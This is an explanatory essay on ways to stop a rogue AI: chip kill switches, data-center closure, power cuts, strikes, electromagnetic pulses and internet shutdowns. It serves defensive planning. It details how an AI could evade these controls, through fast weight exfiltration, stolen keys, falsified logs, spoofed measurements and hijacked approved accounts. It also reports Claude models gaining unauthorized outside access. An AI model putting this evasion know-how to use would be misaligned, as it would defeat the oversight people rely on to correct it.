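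An inspector with a complete list of the world's giant training sites could still overlook a single working copy of an AI, because running a model can take far fewer chips than training it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and at one byte each they take up about 671 gigabytes. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to run the model. The newest frontier models may well be larger, and running thousands of copies at once would take a great many servers.

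File size also roughly indicates how fast a halt has to be. Sending 671 gigabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about nine minutes. Less than a tenth of the file would be sent in the first 35 seconds, and two and a half hours would be enough to send it 16 times. Developers can make transfers much slower by restricting outgoing traffic. They also have to stop any transfer already running, because halting a model's output doesn't necessarily end the programs it has started.

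Colgan and colleagues concede that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere before people can detect it and order one. Their analysis of the later rungs applies to agents that can't move that fast.

### Switches inside the chips

A switch built into the chips might stop copies that the developer can't reach. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, described one version to Hall. Every data center chip would stop working unless it received a message from "the authorities" each minute.

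Such a keep-alive signal has an advantage over a shutdown command, because an AI that controlled the network could block the command and keep running, but blocking the signal would stop the chip.

Each message would need a digital signature, which the authority creates with a secret key and the chip verifies with a public one. It would also need a date or serial number, so that the chip wouldn't accept an old message again. Remote licensing is a slower form of the same idea. The chip receives a signed license for a fixed period or amount of computation, and stops when the license runs out.

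A chip with a long license can keep running during a network failure, but a long license also delays any shutdown. If licenses last 30 days and expire on evenly spread dates, half the chips would stop within 15 days of the authority ending renewals and the rest by day 30, which could give an AI weeks to act. If chips instead needed a new signal every minute, the authority could stop them all almost at once, but a minor fault in its own equipment could do the same.

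There is little sign that anyone has deployed such a switch in AI chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches or back doors, and Nitzberg was still presenting the keep-alive signal as a suggestion in September 2026. A new design would also not affect chips already in use. Some of those might accept a change to their firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, but somebody would have to get their owners to install it.

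Nvidia opposes the idea. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in the August 2025 statement that a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could also use. He compared it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device that gave the government a way to read users' messages and turned out to have security flaws. Reber did not object to optional software that lets owners monitor or disable their own equipment, so the dispute is mostly about whether anyone else should be able to turn a chip off.

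Foreign buyers also have reasons to object. A few days before Reber's statement, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. If American chips came with a switch that American officials could use, some customers would probably buy from other suppliers, and a rogue AI could run on those suppliers' chips.

The security objection is stronger when the attacker is an AI. If it stole the secret key, it could keep its own chips running. If it blocked the signal to everyone else's, it could use the safety measure as a first strike, disabling the computers people were using to respond. Requiring signatures from several authorities makes stealing the key harder, but if a chip needs all of them, the AI has to block only one. Longer licenses would give people time to repair the signal but would slow a shutdown. A good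 design might strike a tolerable balance, but a keep-alive system for every chip could easily leave people worse off than having none.

### Closing the building

The data center's operator is best placed to stop a particular machine, because its staff can reach the equipment and don't need to know the agent's passwords or understand its software. Many computer rooms have an emergency control, intended mainly for fires, that disconnects the equipment from both the grid and its batteries. This control is about as independent of the agent as a switch can be, unless its circuit depends on a compromised computer.

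In the leased-machines example, the operator could disconnect the firm's machines without affecting other tenants if it had accurate records of which machines those were. It would also need a reason to act against a customer who pays its bills and whose own monitoring shows nothing wrong. Somebody outside the firm would have to persuade the operator that the firm's logs were false, and an agent that can falsify logs could probably also send the operator a reassuring message in the firm's name.

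Colgan and colleagues note that an operator might not help because it is unwilling, unreachable, or compromised by the AI. They consider the courts the realistic way to compel private companies that won't act voluntarily, but getting a court order takes time.

Preparation could shorten the delay. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that emergency controls depend on companies deciding in advance how they will respond. For instance, a colocation contract could let the operator disconnect a tenant for an hour on a credible warning, without liability if the warning proved false.

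Engineers design large cloud services to survive the loss of a building by restarting customers' work in another, often automatically. If a cloud company closed one site without suspending the customer's account, its software might restart the AI elsewhere. The company would have to stop the work throughout its system, which would be easy if it knew which account to suspend but hard if the AI had opened several under different names.

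Closing a whole building also disrupts everyone who depends on it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) that AI is becoming integral to the core functions of American critical infrastructure faster than the people who run that infrastructure can guard against the risks. A utility that relied on AI to manage its equipment might lose that service in a shutdown meant to protect it. The building's operators can limit the disruption by separating customers' machines and testing how each service would work without the building, but they have to do this before an emergency.

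### Cutting the power

Cutting grid power is the least selective option and, against a single well-equipped building, one of the least reliable, because data center operators have spent decades and a lot of money making sure a power cut doesn't stop their computers.

When the grid supply fails, batteries take over almost instantly. They typically last a few minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. Many sites store enough fuel to run for a day or more, and can continue for longer if trucks keep delivering it. The generators also power the cooling system, without which the chips would soon overheat.

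How much backup power a site has depends partly on what it does. A training run can resume from a saved copy after an interruption, so its operator has less reason to pay for full backup power. Sites that run services for customers tend to have more, because customers expect those services to stay up. A rogue agent in a commercial data center would probably have the same backup power as those services.

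Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Their description fits two disturbances in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers.

The earlier one occurred in July 2024. A fault on a high-voltage line caused six brief voltage drops in less than 90 seconds, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid. Protective equipment at data centers counted the drops and, after several in quick succession, switched the buildings to their own power. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, and at some sites staff had to reconnect the building by hand.

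The second, on July 22, 2026, was much larger. Data centers drawing 3.8 gigawatts dropped off the grid (Howland, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, 2026). PJM, which runs the grid in that region, called it the largest such event in its history. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Savalia (2026) treats the 2024 disturbance as the precedent.

From inside the building, both events resembled a test of an AI shutdown, though nobody planned them as one, because the grid supply was gone and the computers were still working. They are strong evidence that disconnection won't immediately stop a well-equipped site, but weaker evidence about a cutoff lasting several days, when fuel would run low and old equipment would start to fail.

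Backup power at an AI site might fail sooner than its designers intended. *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (Malik, 2026) reports that rapid swings in the power AI systems draw are making batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out. Relying on such failures would be unwise, because the sites still running would be those with the best-maintained equipment.

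Some data centers hardly need the grid. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* describes companies increasingly using "behind-the-meter" power, which comes from plants on the customer's side of the electricity meter. The utility doesn't control those plants. If one burns gas, people would have to cut off its gas supply instead, which means finding and persuading another company to act.

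A large disconnection can also endanger the grid. Supply and demand have to match at every moment, and when several gigawatts of demand vanish, power plants are suddenly producing too much. In *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, Owens (2026) argues that regulators should set rules for how data centers operate as well as deciding who pays for their connections. In November 2026, PJM and NERC submitted separate proposals on the problem to federal regulators (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

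PJM had been considering "ride-through" standards, which would require data centers to stay connected through short disturbances. These standards are meant to prevent accidental disconnections, and wouldn't by themselves let a utility turn off a site's batteries or generators. Deliberately disconnecting one small building would hardly affect the grid. If officials wanted to disconnect all the data centers in a region, engineers would probably have to do it in stages, which would give an AI more time to respond.

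Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut an AI's power in the United States could fail today, including difficulty finding the machines, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Their ladder includes another obstacle, which is that the agent may have compute in another country, where an American order has no force.

Finding the machines is a problem even in the relatively favorable example, where the agent's hardware is identifiable. Each of the few hundred victim organizations sees a small part of the activity, and much of that may come through accounts that appear legitimate. Investigators have to trace the activity to the firm, learn that its logs are false, and find out where it leases its machines.

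If they succeed, the utility can disconnect the building but probably not the firm's machines alone, because a colocation site's tenants usually share its grid connection. When the building lost grid power, the backup generators would start and supply every tenant's machines, including those running the agent. To stop the agent quickly, the operator would have to turn off the backup power too, and an operator willing to do that could have disconnected the firm's machines without involving the utility.

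## Could the data centers be destroyed?

A government that couldn't get a data center switched off might try to destroy it. An attack doesn't require the operator's help, and backup generators can't run destroyed chips. Someone can restart a data center within hours of a shutdown, and an AI that still controls the operator's systems might do so itself, but replacing a destroyed data center takes months. That longer loss is also a stronger deterrent than an outage the AI can wait out.

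Demolishing the data centers, unlike shutting them down, could not be reversed if it proved to be a mistake. An attack might also destroy the machines' records, which investigators would want in order to find out whether the AI had sent copies of itself elsewhere.

A government also has less reason to destroy a data center in its own country, because police can usually enter it and turn off the machines and generators. An attack makes more sense against a site that police can't enter, most obviously one in another country. Only armed forces could carry out such an attack, and it would probably be an act of war without the host government's consent.

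### How much compute is in a few places

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, building permits and similar evidence. These are the five largest in its figures from late November 2026. The last column gives each site's chips as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

| Site | Owner | Power for computing (megawatts) | H100 equivalents |
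|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Together they have about 4.4 gigawatts, or 28 percent of the 15.7 gigawatts at the 99 sites Epoch AI covers. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. All these numbers are approximate. About four in five of Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

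The 99 sites hold far from all of the world's AI compute. *Largest AI Data Center*, another Epoch publication, estimated that the group's data covered only 26 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of March 2026, or 5.2 million H100 equivalents out of 20.2 million. The five largest sites now have nearly as much compute as all the tracked sites had then, but that is still less than a quarter of what chip manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, and they have sold much more since.

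Epoch has looked hardest for the biggest sites, so it has probably missed few of them. Most of the missing 15 million H100 equivalents are likely to be in smaller or older facilities. If the missing chips were all H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s but have more memory, they would fill nearly 1.9 million eight-chip servers, each able to run a model like DeepSeek's V3.

Counting those smaller facilities is hard. Epoch generally includes a site only if it will use about 100 megawatts or more when complete, though the threshold is lower outside the United States. An eight-chip server uses roughly 10 kilowatts, a ten-thousandth of 100 megawatts. Analysts often identify a giant site by its outdoor cooling equipment, but a few servers in an ordinary office building don't need equipment that would stand out in a satellite picture. A facility's size also doesn't show what is running there,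 since many customers may share it.

### Sabotage as a threat between governments

Most writing about attacks on data centers concerns governments that fear each other's AI. The best-known proposal is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", from *Superintelligence Strategy*. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarizes the proposal's argument that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds a superintelligence alone, so they will sabotage the rival's project, by force if necessary.

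*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks, and then to physical attacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them. At the top, a government might attack many data centers at once or threaten things unrelated to AI. The paper recommends that governments agree on what each rung means, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war. It also recommends improving cyberattacks so that governments have less need of missiles, and suggests joint off-switches as a more cooperative alternative.

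Better computer security could undermine this arrangement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threatening missile strikes. If a rival had hidden its real project, a government might then fire on the wrong data center and risk nuclear war without stopping the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that most past sabotage took place in wartime, and that destroying data centers would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China.

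Attacking data centers would affect a rogue AI differently from a government racing to build a superintelligence. The government still has to finish training its system, which may require a very large site for months, so damage to that site delays it. A rogue AI has already finished training and needs somewhere to run, which may be any of thousands of places.

Escalating slowly also makes less sense against an AI. Governments escalate slowly to give a rival the chance to back down, but an AI could use that time to escape by sending its weights elsewhere. This might take only minutes, so a single public ultimatum might give it enough warning. An AI that had already sent a copy elsewhere would have little reason to give in.

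The host government may be a victim of the AI rather than its sponsor. If officials in both countries agree that a rogue AI is running in a particular building, the host can deal with it more safely than a foreign air force could. An attack becomes tempting when they disagree, perhaps because the host suspects that the claim is a pretext for crippling its AI industry, but that is also when the host is most likely to retaliate.

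### How much damage would be enough?

Critics of mutual sabotage, including MIRI, doubt that it could do more than delay a determined government. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats the viability of repeated sabotage as an open research question. Much of the relevant information is probably classified, so outsiders may not be able to settle the question.

Simple arithmetic shows why delay is the likelier result. Suppose the world's AI compute doubles every year, an attack destroys part of it, and new chips keep arriving on the original schedule. If the attack destroys half, total compute returns to its old level after seven months. If it destroys 90 percent, recovery takes about eleven months. Two years after the larger attack, total compute would be only about four months behind its original path, because most of the chips in use by then would have been made after the attack.

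These assumptions favor recovery. Investors might hesitate to pay for new data centers after such an attack, and chips are no use without buildings and power. If the attack also stopped the factories that make the chips, few new ones would replace those lost. But a frightened government could take over the surviving chips and give them to its leading AI project, which might then lose hardly any time.

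Against a rogue AI, how much computing power survives matters more than how soon the rest is rebuilt. Destroying 90 percent of 20 million H100 equivalents would leave 2 million, enough to run a great many copies of the AI.

An AI's weights could reach the surviving chips even if the AI had never tried to escape. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal an American model's weights if it wanted to. The AI might therefore be running in a foreign laboratory that didn't know it was misaligned.

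Destroying only some of the data centers could still help. An AI's output depends on how many copies it can run and how fast they run. If it lost Colossus 2 and had only 15,000 H100 equivalents scattered across rented servers, it would have about 1 percent of its former computing power. It might plan more slowly, break into fewer systems and take longer to train a successor. People would gain time to search for the remaining copies, unless the attack had also destroyed what they needed for the search.

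### What happened to data centers in the Gulf

There was little direct evidence about attacks on data centers until 2026, when both sides attacked them in the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Egypt Independent counted at least five data centers that Iran and the United States had attacked by that summer, including one in Iran.

In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from fighting the fires. AWS had guards, fences and cameras at the sites to keep out intruders, not drones.

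AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones". A zone is one or more data centers with its own power and cooling, far enough from the other zones that a local accident shouldn't affect them all. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that losing one data center would matter relatively little to Amazon, but that losing several in a zone could leave too little capacity for the work. The attack put two of the three zones in the Emirates out of service, according to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site.

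Chan's early report described the disruption as local and limited, unlike the worldwide outages that software faults at AWS had caused. Christian (2026), who had six more weeks to assess the consequences, described regional and global disruptions in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. The usual forms of redundancy had failed, Christian explained, because several sites were damaged at once. Both accounts fit the idea that redundancy protects well against separate accidents but much less well against an enemy who attacks several sites together.

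At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). In July, Iran attacked the Bahrain site again, and its state media claimed that the attack had destroyed it. In mid-September, more than six months after the first attack, AWS announced that it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of the three zones in the Emirates. It was still working on replacements, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

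The work that had been running in the data centers recovered much faster. Haranas reports that most customers resumed operations in other regions, from backups or by copying data they could still reach. By July, so many had moved that the second attack on Bahrain seemed to have no effect on Amazon's services, according to *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* in Tom's Hardware. But AWS could not recover data that customers had stored only in the lost zone in the Emirates.

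A rogue AI could be in either position. If its only copy was in the building, an attack might destroy it. If it had a backup and somewhere to run it, it could resume work long before anyone rebuilt the site. Amazon wanted to help its customers move, while an AI would have to find new compute on its own, perhaps under a false name. But it might also prepare more carefully than they did.

The Gulf attacks are good evidence that physical damage can keep a data center out of use for at least half a year. They are weaker evidence about how long repairs would take in peacetime, because AWS was working in a war zone and had to expect further attacks. The attacks also hit ordinary cloud facilities, whose customers had no reason to hide.

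A country that destroyed its own data centers would lose computing capacity that it might struggle to replace. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and other American security agencies have little spare capacity to replace what they might lose, particularly in a war. If officials were using the same data center as a rogue AI to track it, destroying that center could weaken their response.

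### When the AI could be anywhere

Vermeer's November 2025 RAND paper considers what options would be left if a rogue AI had spread, or was about to spread, across the world. It assumes that the AI threatens imminent catastrophe for human well-being and for the survival of the American government. Vermeer looked for measures that might have global reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

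Vermeer briefly considered bombing data centers or power plants and concluded that it would be hard to do on a global scale, as one would expect if an AI can run on any of more than a million servers. The paper instead examines three options: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools that would compete with the rogue AI or hunt it.

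Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. Each option depends on several assumptions that would be hard to satisfy even if the threat were obvious and officials were willing to accept great damage. The AI tools seem more promising to Vermeer, but they are speculative and might themselves escape control. Vermeer suggests combining the options, since an AI might find a way around any one of them, but thinks even a combination might not be enough.

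This result depends a lot on the restriction to measures that one country could take quickly, which rules out anything that requires long negotiations with other governments or with companies abroad. Vermeer accepts that planning before a crisis could create more options, including coordinated local and national responses that would do less damage. The paper is therefore best read as a pessimistic assessment of what the United States could improvise alone, and is much less informative about what many countries could do with preparation. Vermeer also calls the analysis preliminary and concludes that preventing such a crisis is all the more important.

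### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes in space produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics on the ground by creating sudden voltages in wires and circuits. In theory, this could disable computers over a wide area even if nobody knew which of them the AI was using. Only governments with nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them could attempt it.

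Vermeer focuses mainly on the fast first part of the pulse, called E1, because it poses the greatest danger to electronics. The standard estimate of its peak strength is 50,000 volts per meter. At that strength, a conductor one centimeter long would pick up about 500 volts, which could permanently damage small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up more. A more powerful weapon doesn't help much, because the field levels off at around this strength.

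Buildings weaken the field. A windowless building with metal siding reduces it about tenfold, so the same one-centimeter conductor would pick up about 50 volts. Concrete and masonry protect less, but still significantly. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity. Tests by the Electric Power Research Institute found that buildings and surge protectors could reduce the damage even in strong fields.

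Large data centers may be among the buildings better protected from an electromagnetic pulse, because of their materials and design. No one can confidently predict how many of their computers would fail, because that depends on the wiring, the direction each device faces, whether it is switched on, and other details that differ from room to room. Vermeer thinks the only way to find out would be to set off a real pulse. A government would therefore be using nuclear weapons without knowing whether they would stop the AI.

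The strongest effects also cover less ground than people often imagine. One burst can affect more than a million square kilometers, but most of that area gets less than half the peak field. Only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Iceland, gets more than three-quarters of it. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land. Covering a tenth of that with a strong field would therefore take about

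15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 bursts.

That number would fall if a weaker field were enough or if the AI's computers were in a smaller area. But if people knew which area, Vermeer thinks other measures, such as cutting power to a group of data centers or a region, would probably be better. If nobody knew where the computers were, 150 bursts would leave nine-tenths of the world's land without a strong pulse, and one working copy of the AI there might be enough for it to recover.

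The power grid may be more vulnerable than the computers. A slower part of the pulse, called E3, could catastrophically damage the equipment that transmits and distributes electricity. Losing the grid would eventually hurt an AI that depended on it, but many homes, water systems and smaller businesses lack the backup power that data centers have. The AI might keep working for days in a shielded building while the people around it had no electricity or telephones.

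A pulse could therefore leave people worse off even if it destroyed most of the AI's hardware. The AI might restore itself from a backup or keep acting through shielded robots, while people would have lost the computers and communications they needed to find it. Vermeer suggests that a pulse might be a last resort against an AI with a strong physical presence, such as robots, but that use is doubtful too because the robots could be shielded.

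Other nuclear powers might also retaliate. Their early-warning systems would detect American missiles, and then their power and communications would start to fail. Vermeer observes that this would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack, even to friendly governments. Before launching, Washington would have to persuade them quickly that the target was an AI, using communication systems that the AI might be able to block or imitate. A government that didn't believe the explanation might launch its own weapons while it still could.

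## Could it be cut off from the network?

Disconnecting a rogue AI from the network could stop it from sending copies of itself to other machines, coordinating with copies already running elsewhere, and acting on anything beyond the equipment around it. People could try to disconnect one data center, a country or the whole internet. Unlike a missile or an electromagnetic pulse, disconnection doesn't have to destroy anything, and people can reconnect the cables if they cut off the wrong machines.

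Cutting an AI off from the network contains it but doesn't remove it. The computers still have power, so the AI keeps running and can use whatever is on its side of the cut. Vermeer, whose RAND paper considers a shutdown of the global internet, notes that people would then have to eradicate the AI by some other means and organize that work without the internet.

An AI that runs in one place and acts in another is the easiest to contain. For example, disconnecting OpenAI's machines during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have stopped the models from doing anything more there, although any program they had left behind could have kept running.

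Isolation is less effective once copies of the AI have spread. The copies would have the same weights, so they would probably make similar decisions without communicating. They could also agree in advance on what to do if they lost contact, much as a British missile submarine carries a sealed letter with the prime minister's orders in case a nuclear strike destroys the government.

### How traffic gets around

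The internet consists of separate networks, about 200,000 by Vermeer's count, which belong to phone companies, universities, cloud companies and others. Every connected machine has a numerical address. Each network sends its neighbors a list of the blocks of addresses it can reach, and they pass this information on to their own neighbors. Routers, the machines that forward traffic, use it to choose the next network on the way to an address. No central office sets the routes, and when one path fails, traffic can usually take another.

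People mostly use names instead of addresses to reach websites, and the domain name system translates each name into a numerical address. The root servers, at the top of the system, direct other computers to the records for each ending, such as ".com". Twelve organizations run the root servers, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But the servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and the computers that handle everyday lookups store recent answers for a while.

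Networks also have to connect physically, and many do so at exchange points, where they hand traffic to each other. Estimates of the number in operation range from just over 1,000 to more than 1,500. More than 99 percent of traffic between continents goes through submarine cables, of which over 600 were in use or planned by early 2025. Large companies also have private links, and sometimes their own undersea cables, which bypass the public exchange points. Satellites add more routes.

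### One building

A data center's own staff can usually isolate it faster than anyone else, because they know which lines enter the building and can reach the equipment. But if an operator cuts the network before stopping the AI, remote halt commands can't get through, and the operator may need people on site to finish the shutdown.

If the operator won't help, a government has to turn to companies outside the building, such as internet carriers and exchange points. Each controls only some of the connections. Colgan and colleagues think the US government's legal powers to compel these companies are ill-suited to the task, untested, or both.

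A single missed line matters because traffic can move to it automatically. Suppose a building has four lines of 100 gigabits per second each and the authorities cut three. The last line could still carry the 671-gigabyte weights of a model like DeepSeek's V3 out of the building in less than a minute.

Developers have also found connections in places they believed were isolated. An article from the office of US Representative Lieu says that Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests in 2026 and found three incidents since April in which its Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to outside companies. OpenAI's models had needed a previously unknown software flaw to get out, but Claude used a connection that an outside vendor should not have provided. In both cases the barrier failed even though its builders had time to prepare it, and people disconnecting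 a building in an emergency would have much less time.

### A whole country

Governments already shut down the internet quite often. The campaign group Access Now counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, a record, according to Telecompaper's *Vodafone research examines growing trend of deliberate internet restrictions*. Many shutdowns are local or brief. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Sudan had ten in eleven days in April 2026, all tied to national exams.

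Four internet shutdowns in early 2026 covered whole countries and were nearly complete. The figures below come from *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) and a post on Iran's reconnection (2026), both by Cloudflare, a company that delivers web traffic for many sites.

| Country | Start | End of the near-total cut | Remaining traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | January 8 | January 27, after brief returns | Near zero |
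| Uganda | January 13 | January 17 | Near zero |
| Iran | February 28 | May 26 | Well under 1% |
| Republic of Congo | March 15 | March 17 | Near zero |

Iran's January shutdown took a little over two hours to stop nearly all internet traffic for about 90 million people, according to *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026). Routes for a newer, little-used type of internet address had started to disappear nearly five hours before the main drop began. Madory considers this an early sign of the shutdown. An AI watching public routing data might have had time to send its weights abroad many times.

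The shutdown was also incomplete. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026) report in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* that about 3 percent of Iran's networks still responded to outside tests, which they think was either measurement error or access the government had kept for approved users. Universities regained their connection for several hours on January 9 through a smaller second gateway. The satellite service Starlink also kept operating, despite jamming in some cities.

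A government trying to stop protests can tolerate leaks like these, because a few connected people can't restore communications for everyone else. But an AI might need only one connection. Approved users would be an obvious target, since an AI that stole one of their accounts could keep communicating after everyone else lost access.

The shutdown that began in February was deeper. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) used daily scans to count the Iranian machines visible from abroad. The count fell from about 935,000 before the first shutdown to between 10,000 and 11,000, or roughly 1 percent. Many of the remaining machines belonged to mobile carriers and the state's own networks. Others only appeared to be in Iran, and their traffic had never passed through the national gateway. Five of one Iranian video company's 15 address blocks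 stayed reachable through a delivery network based in Britain, while the shutdown cut off the other ten.

It was hard to tell from outside whether Iran was connected. Iranian networks kept announcing most of their addresses throughout the shutdown, so anyone who monitored only the announcements would have missed it. Scans falsely suggested a gradual recovery. The number of visible machines rose about sevenfold between early April and mid-May, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that equipment at the gateway was replying on behalf of machines that didn't exist, and that the share of networks outsiders could reach stayed at about 2 percent.

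People trying to contain an AI would need to know whether any connection remained. Ordinary network equipment produced millions of false replies after both Iranian shutdowns, so an AI that controlled some such equipment could probably produce misleading measurements on purpose.

Iran is also unusually easy to isolate. Nearly all its international traffic goes through one state company, and since about 2012 the government has been building a separate domestic network so that essential services can work when the country is disconnected. The United States has many private carriers and far more international connections. Vermeer sees few, if any, central points where one order could stop all traffic.

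A domestic network makes a shutdown easier to bear, but an AI inside the country could still use it to reach any bank or utility connected to it. At the start of the January shutdown, Iran's government cut the domestic network and landlines too, which is closer to what containment would require. For a time, people had trouble even making phone calls.

Satellites may soon make it harder to cut a country off from the internet. In September 2026, Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, warned that if Starlink spread widely, the government would no longer be able to cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut electricity instead. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) treats this as an unusually direct admission that the shutdowns depend on infrastructure the state physically controls. Cutting electricity might work against households with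 satellite terminals, but it's poorly suited to stopping an AI, because a data center with generators and a satellite link could stay online.

### The whole internet

Vermeer concludes that nobody could physically disconnect the entire internet in time to be useful against a rogue AI. Doing so would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous agreement among governments. Even if they shut down every exchange point, submarine cable and satellite operator, large companies' private links and the connections between networks within each country would remain. Traffic would take other routes and slow down.

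Disrupting the systems that route traffic or look up domain names might have a faster global effect, but both have serious limits. To stop routing, the American government would need to control nearly all the large backbone carriers, and most of those are probably based abroad. The domain name system looks easier to disrupt, since all the root operators are in the United States or allied countries. Still, Vermeer expects stored answers to keep many lookups working for about a day.

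An AI may not need the domain name system. People use names because numerical addresses are hard to remember, and Vermeer calls the system "a solution to a human problem". An AI could store the addresses it needed, and a very capable one might set up its own routes through machines it controlled. Shutting down name lookups might therefore disable hospitals and banks while having little effect on the AI.

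How much less the AI depends on these services varies with its circumstances. An AI that rented servers under false names would be more vulnerable than the self-sustaining one that Vermeer assumes, because it would depend on cloud companies to keep running its work and on payment systems to keep its accounts open. Those companies rely on the ordinary internet. But an AI that dependent would also be easier to stop in other ways, such as by closing its accounts.

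A partial shutdown could still slow even a capable AI. A small number of exchange points carry a large share of internet traffic, and Vermeer thinks losing the most important links could disrupt most traffic and cut off some regions. The remaining routes would have much less capacity.

A partial cut in network capacity could keep a rogue AI from spreading quickly to new machines while doing little to stop existing copies from coordinating. A weights file the size of V3's, which a data center can send in minutes, would take about three days over a satellite or household connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. A thousand-word message would still take only a few thousandths of a second to transmit.

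Even a very deep cut can leave a lot of capacity if one user gets all of it. During Uganda's shutdown, traffic at the country's exchange point fell by nearly 99 percent, from about 72 gigabits per second to 1. The remaining gigabit per second could move the same file in an hour and a half.

### Finishing the job offline

The Iranian shutdowns give some idea of what people lose when they go offline. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that Afshin Kolahi, a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, estimated the direct loss at $30 to $40 million a day. The monitoring group NetBlocks put it at more than $37 million. At Kolahi's rate, the loss over the 87 days from February 28 to May 26 would total $2.6 to $3.5 billion.

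Indirect losses are much less certain. OPB reports that Kolahi thinks they were probably twice the direct losses, which would bring the total to $90 to $120 million a day. ASL19 (2026), a group that works on internet freedom in Iran, quotes an estimate of $70 to $80 million for both together, and says it is unclear how the communications ministry calculated its own figure. The war also makes it hard to separate the shutdown's effects from those of air strikes and a blockade.

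About 10 million Iranians have jobs that depend on the internet. During the January shutdown, the government acknowledged that many online businesses couldn't survive more than three weeks offline, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS. The next shutdown lasted more than twelve weeks. Internet traffic later rose to as much as 90 percent of its earlier level, then settled at about 59 percent, IT Brief New Zealand reported.

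A global shutdown would probably do more damage per person, because most countries have no domestic network to fall back on and many depend more on online services than Iran does. Vermeer lists industrial controls, finance, public safety, traffic control and the military among the functions at risk. Governments could reduce the harm by preparing, for example by setting up ways to communicate without the internet.

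The people hunting the AI would lose many of the same services. Investigators normally go online to compare different companies' records when they trace an attack, and engineers normally go online to distribute software updates that fix the vulnerabilities it used. Logging in could also become difficult. The University of Melbourne's *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* notes that Iran's efforts to block encrypted connections can disrupt company email and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A shutdown might therefore lock out an engineer who needed a code from an online service to enter a data center's control system.

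Checking the world's computers would also take a long time. If 10,000 teams each checked ten servers a day, they would need about 19 days to check the roughly 1.9 million that may be outside the data centers Epoch AI tracks. That is nearly as long as the three weeks that many Iranian businesses were expected to last. These inspection rates are illustrative, and the server count leaves out ordinary computers that might store the weights but couldn't run them. The teams would also need a reliable way to recognize the AI and someone to tell them where to look.

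One missed copy could start spreading again as soon as the internet came back. Reconnecting in stages would reduce that risk, because people could begin with networks they had already checked and watch for signs of the AI before adding more. Iran restored access somewhat like this in January, allowing only approved services at first, though its purpose was censorship. Traffic then was only about a quarter of its level before the shutdown, so a cautious return would prolong many of the losses from being offline.

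## Could other AI models be part of the reply?

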